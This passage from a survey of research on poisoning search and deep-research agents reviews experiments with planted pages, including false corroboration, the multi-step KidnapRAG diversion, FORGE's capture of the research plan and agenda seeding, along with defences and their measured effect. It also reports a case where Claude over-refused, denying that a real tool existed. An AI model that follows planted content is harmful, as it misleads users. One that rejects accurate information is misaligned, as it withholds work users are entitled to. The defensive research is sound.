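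The agent also repeated the attack's language about outdated sources in 63% of its wrong answers, compared with 34% for plain RAG. Korn suggests that repeated searching gives the model more opportunities to pick up this language. Another possible explanation is that the agent tends to describe its search in its answer, so it writes more about its sources whether or not the attack's claims about them influenced it.

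His results have several limits. The attacker knew each question and its correct answer but did not tailor the planted passage to each design. Someone who expected an agent could plant a second page to answer its follow-up search, so a tailored attack may succeed more often than the 43.8% measured for the agent. The recursive model read about 260 times as many passages as plain RAG, and its resistance may come from the extra evidence, the way it processes that evidence, or both. GPT-5-mini had probably learned many of the answers in training and may have ignored some planted passages for that reason. An agent asked about an obscure pump would not have such knowledge. The study is also a preprint by a single author, and it tested one model on one set of questions, most of which need only one fact.

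### Recognising bad evidence or outweighing it

An agent can reach the right answer by noticing that a page is unreliable or by reading enough reliable pages to outweigh it. The second method fails when an attacker plants more pages.

Korn's agent seldom reported problems with the evidence. Another copy of GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, labeled 14.9% of the agent's answers under the CorruptRAG attack as both correct and flagging a problem. Human checks found that the judge applied this label about twice as often as it should have, so the true figure is probably 7% to 8%, compared with 3% to 4% for plain RAG. The agent may have detected problems that it didn't report, but most of its correct answers included no warning.

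Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, measured recognition separately from the final answer. They asked ten agents for product recommendations and planted pages promoting invented brands among 72,039 real web pages. The agents had to choose which pages to open from search results that showed only titles, addresses and timestamps.

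The planted pages came in three versions, each with the same brand, false claim and number of pages. The first only stated the claim. The second placed it in a natural-looking guide, ranking or review. The third added fabricated support, such as ratings, certifications, reports and user feedback. Bi and colleagues counted an agent as fooled if its final answer was at all positive about the fake brand, even if it only called the brand "worth considering". They included only runs in which the agent saw the brand in a search result or on a page. In the table, the arrow shows the change when the prompt warned the agent about poisoned evidence.

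| Model | Bare claim | Claim in a guide or review | Claim with fabricated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 38.6% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 47.6% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 32.3% → 24.2% | 35.9% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.7% → 35.5% | 59.3% → 42.6% | 69.4% → 60.3% |

Fabricated support made bad evidence much harder for the agents to recognise, though it didn't make every model easier to fool. A judge model, GPT-5.5, scored each run from 0 to 2 for whether the agent identified evidence as unverifiable or only apparently independent. Without the warning, the average score across the ten agents fell from 1.02 for bare claims to 0.33 for claims with fabricated support.

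Bi and colleagues also compared letting the model choose what to read with giving it a fixed set of pages, using Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. The fixed version ran one search and had the model answer from the contents of the top pages. Both models were fooled less often in the agentic version, with and without the warning. This held even among questions where both versions had encountered the planted brand, so the agent's advantage didn't come only from missing the bad pages. But the recognition scores barely improved, and the answers were mostly no more useful, and sometimes less.

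Choosing what to read therefore seems to help an agent avoid a bad recommendation without helping it see what is wrong with the evidence. For example, it might read more about established brands and end up preferring them. The agent also had up to ten rounds to work, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. Letting a model reason explicitly before it acted did improve both measures. With the standard prompt, the rate at which Kimi K3 was fooled fell from 47.8% to 38.1%, and its recognition score rose from 0.50 to 1.33.

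Agents seldom checked a suspicious brand by running a search to verify it and then opening a new page that the attacker hadn't planted. They did so in about 2% of runs without the warning and about 17% with it. With the warning, agents checked equally often whichever version of the pages they saw, but they endorsed the fake brand in 28.6% of runs with bare claims and 38.6% with fabricated support. Agents accepted the brand and then checked it in only 23 runs with the warning, too few to show how often checking changes an agent's conclusion.

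Warnings had mixed results elsewhere too. *SafeSearch* (2025) used language models to generate 300 test cases in which unreliable search results threaten an agent or its user. The cases cover five kinds of risk, including misinformation and indirect prompt injection. Reminding the agent to be careful gave only limited protection.

### False corroboration

Readers normally become more confident when several sources agree, which is sensible if the sources reached their conclusions independently. False corroboration makes pages with one origin look like independent support. For example, the dealer could publish a technical bulletin, a news item and a forum post, all with the false part number.

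Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested six attacks on agents built on 13 models. They call their test SearchGEO. It has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and each attack tries to get the agent to recommend a particular product or service. The agent's first search always returned the planted material among ten results, and most of the rest were real. Averaged over the models, the success rates were:

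| Planted material | Agent recommended the attacker's choice |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page | 0.3% |
| False claims hidden in a page | 2.4% |
| A search snippet that doesn't match its page | 1.2% |
| One page that imitates an institution | 14.2% |
| Three apparently independent pages that agree | 24.8% |
| An imitation institution, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

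Hidden instructions almost never worked, while ordinary-looking evidence often did. A filter that looks only for commands would miss the most effective attacks in this test. For most models, the last attack was at least as effective as three pages with no visible connection, even though it should be the easiest to discount, because its citations show that the review and the forum post depend on the first page.

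Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted results for one model, Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one apparently independent page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single institutional source or moving the planted results up or down the list made little difference. The model evidently detected when two results came from the same source, but not when one author had written pages under different names.

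More searching didn't reliably protect the agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran 4.90 searches per case and recommended the attacker's choice in 9.1% of attacked cases. GPT-5.4-mini ran 1.36 searches and did so in 0.8%, apparently because it relied more on prior knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 2.31 searches and never recommended the attacker's choice. It often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the others, so it seems to have detected the attack.

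An agent can also be too suspicious. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked which add-on to install for OpenClaw, a personal assistant program. When the search results included three planted pages promoting an invented add-on, Claude refused to recommend it in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten and supplied the installation command. But with genuine search results, Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on existed. A low attack success rate is less impressive if the agent would also have rejected accurate information.

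*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) examines how copies of a claim affect the search itself. Agents answered questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, using at most four searches that each returned up to three passages. The researchers added paraphrased copies of a false answer to a collection of 21 million passages. They left the passage with the true answer in the collection, so the agents could still find it.

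One copy of the planted document changed between 29% and 48% of previously correct answers to the false one, depending on the model, and eight copies changed between 58% and 66%. The copies filled the top results, and the agents stopped searching early because they seemed to have an answer. Search-R1, the agent trained by reinforcement learning to search, made about 1.9 searches per question, down from 2.49.

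Whether the agent reached the original passage made a large difference. Yang and colleagues compared three agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, one untrained and two trained in different ways:

| Measure, as a range over the three agents | One copy | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the original passage | 53% to 72% | 20% to 31% |
| Adopted the false answer after finding it | 27% to 39% | 25% to 34% |
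| Adopted the false answer without finding it | 52% to 66% | 70% to 85% |

Agents that had the original in their context resisted eight copies about as well as they resisted one. Part of the difference between the last two rows may come from the questions, since an agent is more likely to find the original when the question is easy. Still, the pattern suggests that the copies mislead agents mainly by keeping the original out of the context. If so, a defence that only filters or compares retrieved passages can't recover what the agent never retrieved. The agent would have to keep searching after finding eight pages that agree, when a normal stopping rule would let it finish.

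That seems to conflict with the result that repeating one source had little effect on Gemini 3 Flash, but the two tests differed. Chen and colleagues replaced at most three of ten results, so at least seven honest results remained. Yang and colleagues' agents saw only three passages per search, and eight paraphrases could easily fill all three places. Yang and colleagues also used smaller, older models.

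Training can change this behaviour. Yang and colleagues trained agents to search past repeated claims by rewarding them for reaching the original evidence. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct answers lost when eight copies were present fell to 29–31%.

### True evidence for the wrong question

An attacker can mislead an agent with a true document. For example, the register might also hold a real notice that the recall on CP-2209, a similar pump, has ended. An agent that reads it carelessly could tell the repair firm that its own pump is safe.

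In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of mistake. They made small wording changes to benchmark questions that changed the answers, and planted accurate documents about the rewritten questions. The agents were asked the original questions. Across three models and four benchmarks of 100 questions each, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. In the worst case, the Tongyi DeepResearch model's accuracy fell from 69.3% to 52.0%, and it gave the answer to the rewritten question in 27.0% of runs.

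On the same benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 runs for each model and found that the planted documents appeared in the search results every time. Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs, while Gemini did so in two. Gemini's choice of what to open may have protected it, but two models are too few to show that opening fewer documents caused the difference.

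The planted documents are accurate, so filtering out falsehoods wouldn't help. They can even be useful. On another benchmark, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3% with the planted documents, and in at least one case it used the neighbouring answer as a clue. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the original question's conditions fixed and state exactly what each piece of evidence supported, the share of runs in which it adopted the wrong answer fell from 20.7% to 14.3%. When no documents were planted, the instruction barely affected its accuracy.

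### Pages that agents already read

An attacker may not need to predict all of an agent's searches, because different queries often lead to the same few pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems that search the web and write reports. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where the public can add content. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

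In an attack they call WARP, Zhang and colleagues added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to one of these frequently retrieved pages. They did this in a simulation that altered search results on their way to the agent, so they never changed the real pages. The attack could work only if the agent's own search returned the chosen page:

P(report names the product) = P(search returns the page) × P(report names the product | search returns the page)

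For Co-STORM, one of the three systems, this comes to roughly 0.61 × 0.51 ≈ 0.31. So one short addition put an invented name in about three reports out of ten, without the attacker knowing the user's question or the agent's queries. Across the three systems, the search returned the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, and 38% to 51% of the reports written from those runs named the product. (The paper's abstract describes that second range as a citation rate for all reports, but the results show that it is the narrower figure.)

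These numbers come from tests where the agent sees only a short search snippet, about a third of which is planted text. When the agent could read whole Reddit threads, the planted text was at most 4% of what it read, yet 30% to 53% of the exposed reports named the product. OmniThink, the most resistant of the three systems in the snippet setting, includes only the text most similar to the section it is writing, so it dropped some of the planted text before writing.

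All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, and current models might be less easily misled by planted documents. Zhang and colleagues couldn't attack commercial systems without altering the live web, so they checked what those systems cite. Sites that accept public contributions made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, compared with 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. Which sites an agent tends to read may therefore matter more than how many searches it runs.

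### When someone else supplies the page

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested a model with a request that named a web address, as when a user pastes a link, so the model didn't choose its source. The experiment had no attacker, and it measured whether the model helped with a harmful request, not whether it believed something false. It is still relevant here because it separates using a retrieval tool from choosing what to retrieve.

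Nawal and colleagues collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and tested eight open models. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full help. The models saw the same page in three ways:

| How the page reached the model | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| In the prompt, as reference text | 2.47 |
| Through a tool, with the harmful request in the same message | 2.66 |
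| Through a tool, with the harmful request in a later message | 2.44 |

Fetching the page with a tool offered no protection. The models were slightly more compliant when one message asked them both to fetch the page and to carry out the request. Nawal and colleagues attribute this to a model's tendency to finish a task it has started. But the prompts were also worded differently, and the gap between the first two conditions is small and doesn't appear for every model.

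Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the harmfulness score by an average of 25% compared with no page. This effect and the previous one were strongest when the page was closely related to the request. An agent that is good at finding relevant pages could therefore be more exposed to this problem, even if every page is honest and well meant.

### Why the success rates can't be compared

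Even within one experiment, the attack success rate depends on which runs the researchers include. For a plain false passage against plain RAG, Korn reports four rates from the same set of answers:

| Questions included | Attack success |
|---|---|
| All of them | 32.8% |
| Those where the system retrieved the passage | 52.1% |
| Those the system answered correctly without an attack | 30.7% |
| Those that meet both conditions | 49.3% |

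None of these is wrong. The first estimates how often the attack works overall, and the second how often it works once the passage has been found. But it would be a mistake to compare the first rate from one study with the second from another. The studies also define success differently and give the attacker different advantages:

| Study | Runs included | What counts as success | What the attacker could do |
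|---|---|---|---|
| Korn | Questions answered correctly without an attack | The attacker's answer appears and the right one isn't given | Plant one passage per question |
| Bi and colleagues | Runs in which the agent saw the fake brand | Any positive mention of the brand | Plant 770 pages across 154 brands |
| Chen and colleagues | All attacked cases | Recommending the attacker's choice | Place up to three results in the first search |
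| Yang and colleagues | Questions answered correctly without an attack | Switching to the false answer | Plant up to eight copies of a claim |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Lazy Grounding* | All attacked runs | Giving the neighbouring question's answer | Plant only true documents |
| Zhang and colleagues, WARP | Runs in which the search returned the altered page | Naming the invented product | Add about 13 words to an existing page |

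Luo and colleagues argue that studies of such attacks should always report what the attacker knows and can do, because the rates aren't comparable otherwise. Editing a popular page is quite different from publishing a new one that nobody may find. In Chen and colleagues' study, the attacker was guaranteed a place in the results.

A yes-or-no measure can also miss partial success. In Chen and colleagues' test, when the attack using pages that cite each other failed to win a recommendation, it still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's aim in 15.0% of cases.

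Comparisons within a study are safer, and two of these studies compared an agent with fixed delivery on the same planted material. Korn found that the agent was fooled less often, as did Bi and colleagues, but neither study gave the fixed system the same amount of computation as the agent.

The ranking of models changes from one attack to another. Gemini 3 Flash was the most easily fooled of the 13 models in Chen and colleagues' test, recommending the attacker's choice in 31.4% of cases, but it was the most resistant of the three models in the *Lazy Grounding* experiments.

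## Experiments in which planted pages steer the next search

Most of the planted pages described so far contained the attacker's conclusion. But what an agent reads also affects what it searches for next, and those results affect later searches, so a planted page can change the final answer even if it contains nothing about the user's question.

In the coolant pump case, the dealer's page leads the agent to search the register for CP-2290 instead of CP-2207. If the agent also searches the web for CP-2290, most of the results will probably come from the dealer, who made up the number.

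### Leading the agent away in stages

KidnapRAG, which Choi and colleagues published in July 2026, uses several documents that the agent reads one after another. Each has one of three roles:

1. A bait document matches one of the agent's ordinary searches. It presents the original question as faulty and directs the agent to look up an invented subject instead.
2. Chain-link documents are the only pages on that subject. Each one reassures the agent that it is on the right track and supplies another search.
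3. The last document tells the agent what to answer.

To write the bait, the attacker first asks the system the target question and notes the searches it runs, which several commercial products show to users. The other documents work for any question, because by then the agent is looking up the invented subject and not the user's question.

In one example, agents were asked whether two named plants were both orchids. Agents that read ordinary planted documents noticed a conflict and looked up the second plant. The agent that read the bait document searched for a quotation by a person who doesn't exist, followed the chain of searches to its end and gave the attacker's answer.

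Choi and colleagues used 100 questions from each of three datasets of questions that require combining several facts. They tested two models in the ReAct loop and two in WebThinker, a framework designed for reasoning models. They measured accuracy as the share of responses that contain the right answer, and attack success as the share that contain the attacker's chosen text.

| Framework and model | HotpotQA accuracy, no attack → KidnapRAG | KidnapRAG success, HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG success, HotpotQA | KidnapRAG success, MuSiQue | KidnapRAG success, 2WikiMultihopQA |
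|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.68 → 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.75 → 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 0.71 → 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.68 → 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current agents may do better. The figures also overstate the attack's effectiveness, because they come from the most successful of five chain lengths. For Llama on HotpotQA, success ranged from 0.46 to 0.64 depending on the length.

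These documents contain explicit commands, and the attacker's "answer" is a fixed phrase unrelated to the question, so KidnapRAG is closer to a prompt injection spread over several searches than to an attempt to convince the agent of a false fact. With Qwen2.5, an older and much simpler injection did nearly as well, scoring 0.35 on HotpotQA and 0.61 on MuSiQue. With the other three models, no rival attack succeeded more than 21% of the time. KidnapRAG beat the strongest rival by a statistically significant margin in nine of the twelve combinations of model and question set.

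Choi and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the attack, on HotpotQA | Llama: accuracy | Llama: attack success | QwQ: accuracy | QwQ: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| No bait | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| No chain links | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| No final document | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
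| Everything merged into one document | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The most informative result is in the last row, where the same content was far less effective in a single document than in sequence, and barely worked on QwQ. The row above shows how much harm the diversion does by itself. Without the final document, the attacker can't get his phrase into the answer, but Llama still missed most of the questions it would otherwise have got right, while QwQ mostly recovered.

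Hiding the agent's searches from the public would make planted pages harder to write. When the attacker couldn't see the searches, the attack's success rate against QwQ on HotpotQA fell from 0.51 to 0.38, but its success rate against DeepSeek stayed at 0.23.

Three existing defences gave uneven protection. One repeats the user's instructions after the retrieved text, another marks that text as external data, and the third filters suspicious passages. With QwQ, all three cut the attack success rate to between 0.10 and 0.18 and brought accuracy back to between 0.57 and 0.67. With Llama, repeating the instructions didn't help, and the attack success rate was 0.66. Marking the text cut that rate to 0.22, but accuracy was only 0.11, so the agent usually gave neither the attacker's phrase nor the right answer.

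### Capturing the plan

A deep research agent breaks a broad question into sub-questions, searches for each one and writes a long report. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks the step where the agent chooses the sub-questions.

The planted documents read like short research articles and don't need to give the model any commands. Each starts from something uncontroversial and argues, step by step, towards one claim. The claims build on each other. The first document supplies a premise for the second, and the last presents the attacker's story as a conclusion shared by several lines of research.

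In the worked example, a user asks about the current state of commercial nuclear fusion. The attacker wants the report to conclude that mainstream magnetic fusion has failed and that "sonofusion" is taking over. The agent reads the planted articles while planning, makes sonofusion a separate sub-question, and searches for it. That search returns more of the attacker's articles.

A long report can be partly wrong, so Pan and colleagues scored how much of it the attack had affected. They had a model extract 30 claims from each report and decide which ones matched claims in the planted documents:

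infection = Σ infected(c) · w(c) / Σ w(c)

Here infected(c) is 1 if claim c matches a planted claim and 0 otherwise. The weight w(c) ranges from 4 for a plain fact to 8 for a claim that frames the whole topic. The weights are a judgement call, but five other weightings showed the same broad trends.

The experiment tested GPT Researcher, an open agent, on 25 questions, using OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. For every search, the software mixed the planted documents with real web results and passed on only the highest-ranked ones. With five planted documents per question, the average infection was 26.4%. It was highest for questions about future trends, at 35.1%, and was 14.2% for comparisons of methods, perhaps because a comparison gives the agent a structure that is harder to change.

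There are two ways the planted documents could do this. They might simply supply more bad evidence for each sub-question, or they might change the sub-questions. Pan and colleagues separated the two by saving the lists of sub-questions from runs with one and with five planted documents. They then reran the searches for each list with either one or five documents available:

| Source of the sub-questions | One planted document in the searches | Five planted documents in the searches |
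|---|---|---|
| Run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first list, four extra planted documents made no difference because the agent rarely asked about anything they covered. Changing the list added 8.7 points without any extra documents in the searches. This is the clearest evidence that capturing the agent's plan matters more than the amount of planted material.

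The table slightly exaggerates the contrast. Runs with one document always used the first in the chain, which mostly states an accepted premise, so the planner had seen little of the attacker's story when it produced the first list. The figures are also noisy. An ordinary run with five documents on the same 25 questions scored 26.4%, compared with 29.5% in the equivalent cell of the table.

More rounds of research did not weaken the attack or clearly strengthen it. With three planted documents, the infection rate stayed between 13% and 16% at every number of rounds tested. Reports from fewer rounds openly adopted the attacker's view of the topic, while those from more rounds tended to restate it as ordinary facts, which a reader would find harder to notice.

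As a remedy, Pan and colleagues propose root query anchoring, in which the software stores the user's original question and puts it back into the prompt whenever the agent creates sub-questions or follow-up questions. On ten of the questions, this cut infection from 38.5% to 18.3%. The next best defence, retrieving more documents per search, lowered it to 23.9%.

The anchored reports also scored higher for quality, at 0.62 against 0.50. But they came from attacked runs, so the gain may just reflect less time spent on the attacker's topic, and it doesn't show whether anchoring would hinder an agent on an ordinary question. Infection also fell in two other research systems, from 7.5% to 4.0% and from 15.9% to 6.6%, but scores varied too much between questions for a sample of ten to measure the effect well. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the defence could write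 documents that stay close to the original question.

### One planted result in every search

Both of these attacks depend on the agent's search engine finding the right planted document at the right moment. *Breadcrumbing Search Agents* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who avoids this problem by controlling a place in the search results. According to Luo and colleagues, the work starts from the observation that agents follow up and cross-check, which often dilutes the effect of a single planted page. The attack succeeds much more often if the attacker can add one entry to the results of every query and coordinate the entries across the whole run.

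That attacker needs more power than someone who only publishes a web page. Luo and colleagues list advertising slots, compromised search services and malicious search tools as possible routes. But the attacker can keep the planted share small in every search. If each search returns ten results, one planted entry is 10% of them, the same proportion that RobustRAG's guarantee mostly assumes. That guarantee covers only one search, whereas here the attacker can tailor the planted entry in the second search to whatever the first search led the agent to ask.

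Luo and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure an attacker's strength by the number of entries planted per round instead of the total. This seems right for agents that search many times. If an attacker plants ten pages and all of them appear in the first search, the attacker can't influence the second unless one of those pages changes the query.

### Changing when the agent stops

Retrieved text can also affect how long an agent keeps searching. In *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, Zhou and Wang (2025) had a language model rewrite documents to sound either full of hesitation about the evidence or certain that everything was settled. The rewritten documents kept the same names, dates and places and gave the agent no instructions.

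The attack is based on the idea that models pick up the tone of what they read. A hesitant document makes an agent keep checking, while a confident one makes it stop too early. In tests on HotpotQA and FEVER, the attack increased the number of reasoning steps by up to 4.4 times or caused mistakes from stopping too soon.

A passage that presents a well-documented birth date as doubtful makes a false claim about the evidence, even if it doesn't change the date, so Zhou and Wang's description of the facts as unaltered is not quite accurate. A fact-checker that compared only names and dates would still miss the false claim.

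Their proposed monitor ignores the documents and watches the agent. One of its measures detects an agent that is going round in circles:

V_t = ½ (1 + cos(E(q_t), average of E(q_1), …, E(q_{t−1})))

E turns a query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine compares the latest query with the average of the earlier ones. A value near 1 means the agent is asking the same thing again. The measure would detect an agent that keeps searching for a birth date, but probably not one following KidnapRAG's chain, because every search in that chain is new.

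### Inventing a criterion

KidnapRAG diverts the agent from the user's question. The attack that Luo and colleagues call agenda seeding keeps the agent on the question but changes its standard for a good answer. This attack doesn't require a command or a claim that the attacker's product is the best.

They tested it on product recommendations in a closed collection of pages. For each of 20 product categories, such as portable power stations and robot vacuums, they invented five products so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. They assigned each product scores on four ordinary criteria. One product led on three of the four, which made it the correct recommendation. The attacker wanted to promote the product that ranked third.

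A language model then wrote 18 honest pages per category, including reviews, forum threads and buying guides. In a sparse version, the category under attack had only six, to imitate a topic that few people write about. The attacker added three pages, each on its own website:

- A buying guide agrees with the honest pages about which products are good, but adds a passage on an invented measure that reviewers supposedly overlook. It never mentions the attacker's product.
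- A laboratory report gives results for the invented measure, with the attacker's product far ahead.
- A technical explainer describes the measure and also puts the attacker's product ahead.

The agent searched in three rounds. It started with three queries, then wrote two or three new ones in each later round after reading the results. It then wrote a short report with a ranking and a top pick. In one run on power stations, the first round returned the buying guide and the explainer. In the second round, the agent searched for the invented measure by name and found the laboratory report. Its final report ranked the attacker's product first, although that product led on none of the four ordinary criteria.

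Luo and colleagues compared this with two other ways of using three pages. In the first, the pages openly promoted the attacker's product with statistics and expert quotations, which is known as generative engine optimisation. In the second, each of those pages also included a one-sentence request for AI assistants to recommend the product. Each figure in the table covers 100 runs, pooled across Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.

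| Attack | Attacker's product on top, 18 honest pages | Attacker's product on top, 6 honest pages | Best product on top, 18 honest pages | Best product on top, 6 honest pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Open promotion | 0% | 6% | 98% | 93% |
| Promotion with an instruction | 5% | 1% | 94% | 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% | 80% | 64% |

Agenda seeding significantly outperformed both open promotion and no attack on both collections (p < 0.0001). Open promotion had a significant effect only on the sparse collection (p = 0.031), and the added instruction had no significant effect on either collection.

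The promotional pages failed because the honest reviews contradicted them, even though the agents read those pages in every run and cited them in nearly all. No honest page mentioned the invented measure, so none contradicted it, and at least 96% of the reports included it.

The models differed greatly in how they used the measure. Qwen chose the attacker's product in 22.5% of runs on the larger collection and 47.5% on the sparse one, and Kimi did so in 30% on both. DeepSeek wrote about the measure in every report but based its top pick on it in only 2.5% of runs on the larger collection and 7.5% on the sparse one. Luo and colleagues had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Kimi K3 was harder to fool with reasoning on in Bi and colleagues' experiments, so the other models' results might also improve with it on.

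### One round against three

If choosing further searches exposes an agent to attack, limiting it to one round of search should make it safer. Luo and colleagues tested this on the larger collection with Qwen and DeepSeek. The attacker's product came top in 5 of 80 runs (6.2%) with one round and 10 of 80 (12.5%) with three, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

The share of reports that mentioned the invented measure rose from 65% (52 runs) with one round to 95% (76 runs) with three. That increase looks too large to be chance. So extra rounds probably make the measure more likely to appear in the report, but the experiment is too small to show whether they change the recommendation.

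One round of searching gives only partial protection because ordinary queries about the product can retrieve the planted pages in that round. Across all three models, agents searched for the invented measure in 72% of runs on the larger collection and 88% on the sparse one. But the first round had already retrieved at least one page about the measure in 40% of runs on the larger collection and 82% on the sparse one.

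Removing the buying guide while keeping the other two pages lowered the attacker's share of top picks from 12.5% to 10.0% on the larger collection and from 27.5% to 18.8% on the sparse one, but neither drop was statistically significant. The test's only significant result was that the guide made the agent less likely to choose the best product on the sparse collection (p = 0.035).

### Four defences against agenda seeding

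Luo and colleagues ran four defences with Qwen and DeepSeek on both collections, giving 160 runs per figure:

| Defence | Best product on top, no attack | Attacker's product on top, agenda seeding | Best product on top, agenda seeding | Tokens per run, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% | 10,400 |
| Injection detection | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% | 17,600 |
| Query anchoring | 100% | 20.0% | 75.0% | 10,300 |
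| Verification prompting | 86.2% | 8.8% | 66.2% | 10,700 |
| Provenance tagging | 100% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 10,500 |

In injection detection, a second model reads every new page and discards any that contains instructions for an AI. It caught every such page and discarded no honest ones. It did not help against agenda seeding, whose pages contain no instructions, and it increased token use by 69%.

Query anchoring here means that the software compares each follow-up query with the user's question and drops the query if its meaning is too far away, whereas the version in *FORGE* repeats the question in the prompt. The filter cut the share of runs that searched for the invented measure from 75.6% to 54.4%, but the attacker's product came top just as often. A query about how a new measure applies to power stations is still close in meaning to a question about power stations, so the filter caught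 only 39.2% of such queries. It also dropped 9.1% of the follow-up queries in runs with no attack, and it has no effect on pages found in the first round.

Those differences may explain why anchoring worked for Pan and colleagues and failed here. Sonofusion is outside mainstream fusion research, so restating the question may remind the agent what else to cover. But an extra criterion for comparing products looks like something a thorough researcher would investigate. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a defence could remove many of the attacker's claims from a long report without changing its main recommendation.

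Verification prompting is an instruction for the agent to cross-check its sources, distrust measures that only a few of them report, and rely on claims that several independent sources support. It was the only defence with a large effect. The attacker's share of top picks fell from 20.0% to 8.8% (p < 0.001). In a separate test of 20 runs with Kimi, it fell from 30% to zero.

With this defence, the agent declined to name a top pick in 12.5% of runs without an attack and 22.5% of runs under attack, which is why it picked the best product less often than it did without the defence. Luo and colleagues count this against the method, but it can also be read more favourably, because declining to choose cut wrong recommendations under attack from about 27% of runs to about 11%. A report with no recommendation is a nuisance for someone choosing a vacuum cleaner, but it may be much better than a confident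 mistake for a firm deciding whether to keep running a pump.

Luo and colleagues devised a method called provenance tagging. The software looks for a named concept in each follow-up query and checks how many websites have mentioned it so far. If only one has, it labels the pages that the query brings in as descended from a single source, and the agent's instructions in the prompt are not to base its conclusion on them alone. The reasoning is sound, since pages found by searching for an invented term will all mention it, so their agreement proves little.

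This defence added almost no overhead. It prevented eight of the 32 attacks that had succeeded without it and caused no new ones (p = 0.008). But it applied in only 21.2% of attacked runs, because the agent had often found the measure on more than one site before searching for it. An attacker who knows about the defence can arrange this deliberately. When Luo and colleagues replaced the explainer with a second buying guide on another website, tagging reduced the attacker's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%, which is not a significant difference. The replacement barely weakened the attack, since the success rate without any defence had been 20.0% with the original pages. Counting websites is a poor test of independence because anyone can open another one, which is again the problem of false corroboration.

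DeepSeek's behaviour suggests another approach, not included in these tests, in which the agent ranks the products with and without the new criterion and tells the user if the winner changes. This would be similar to looking up both part numbers in the pump case.

### Resisting one page and following several

These results seem to conflict with Korn's experiment, in which a single planted passage fooled the agent much less often than plain RAG. Much of the difference comes from the type of attack, since Korn's passages stated a false answer but were not written to direct the next search. KidnapRAG found similar resistance when it tested PoisonedRAG, an attack on plain RAG, which succeeded at most 9% of the time against the four agents on HotpotQA. An agent's resistance to documents written for plain RAG is therefore weak evidence that it would resist documents written for agents.

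The outcome also depends on where the follow-up searches lead. While they return to honest sources, more searching dilutes the planted page's influence, and the agent has a good chance of recovering. This happened with the openly promotional pages, which the honest reviews outweighed. Once a page has changed the plan, more searching can have the opposite effect, because the new queries match mostly the attacker's pages. In Pan and colleagues' table, four extra planted documents had no effect on an agent with a mostly sound plan, but added 6.7 points for one whose plan the attack had already shaped.

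These experiments don't establish that an agent is more vulnerable to a tailored attack than a fixed system is. Neither KidnapRAG nor FORGE tested plain RAG under the same attack. The agenda-seeding tests included a one-round agent, but it wrote its own three queries, so it wasn't a fixed system. Plain RAG would never run a follow-up search for an invented subject mentioned in a planted page, but it might obey a command in the first document it read.

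The success rates also come from conditions that favour the attacker. Choi and colleagues assumed that the search system had indexed the planted documents, and they prepared five for each search they had observed. Pan and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound because their simulation left out spam filtering and website reputation. The agenda-seeding agent searched at most 360 honest pages, far fewer than a real search engine would cover.

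One way to rule out hijacking is to fix the agent's control flow before it reads anything untrusted. Luo and colleagues argue that this can protect actions such as sending the finished report, but not the direction of the research, since a research agent is useful because it changes its plan based on what it finds.

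## Experiments on choosing among tools, and on what requests reveal

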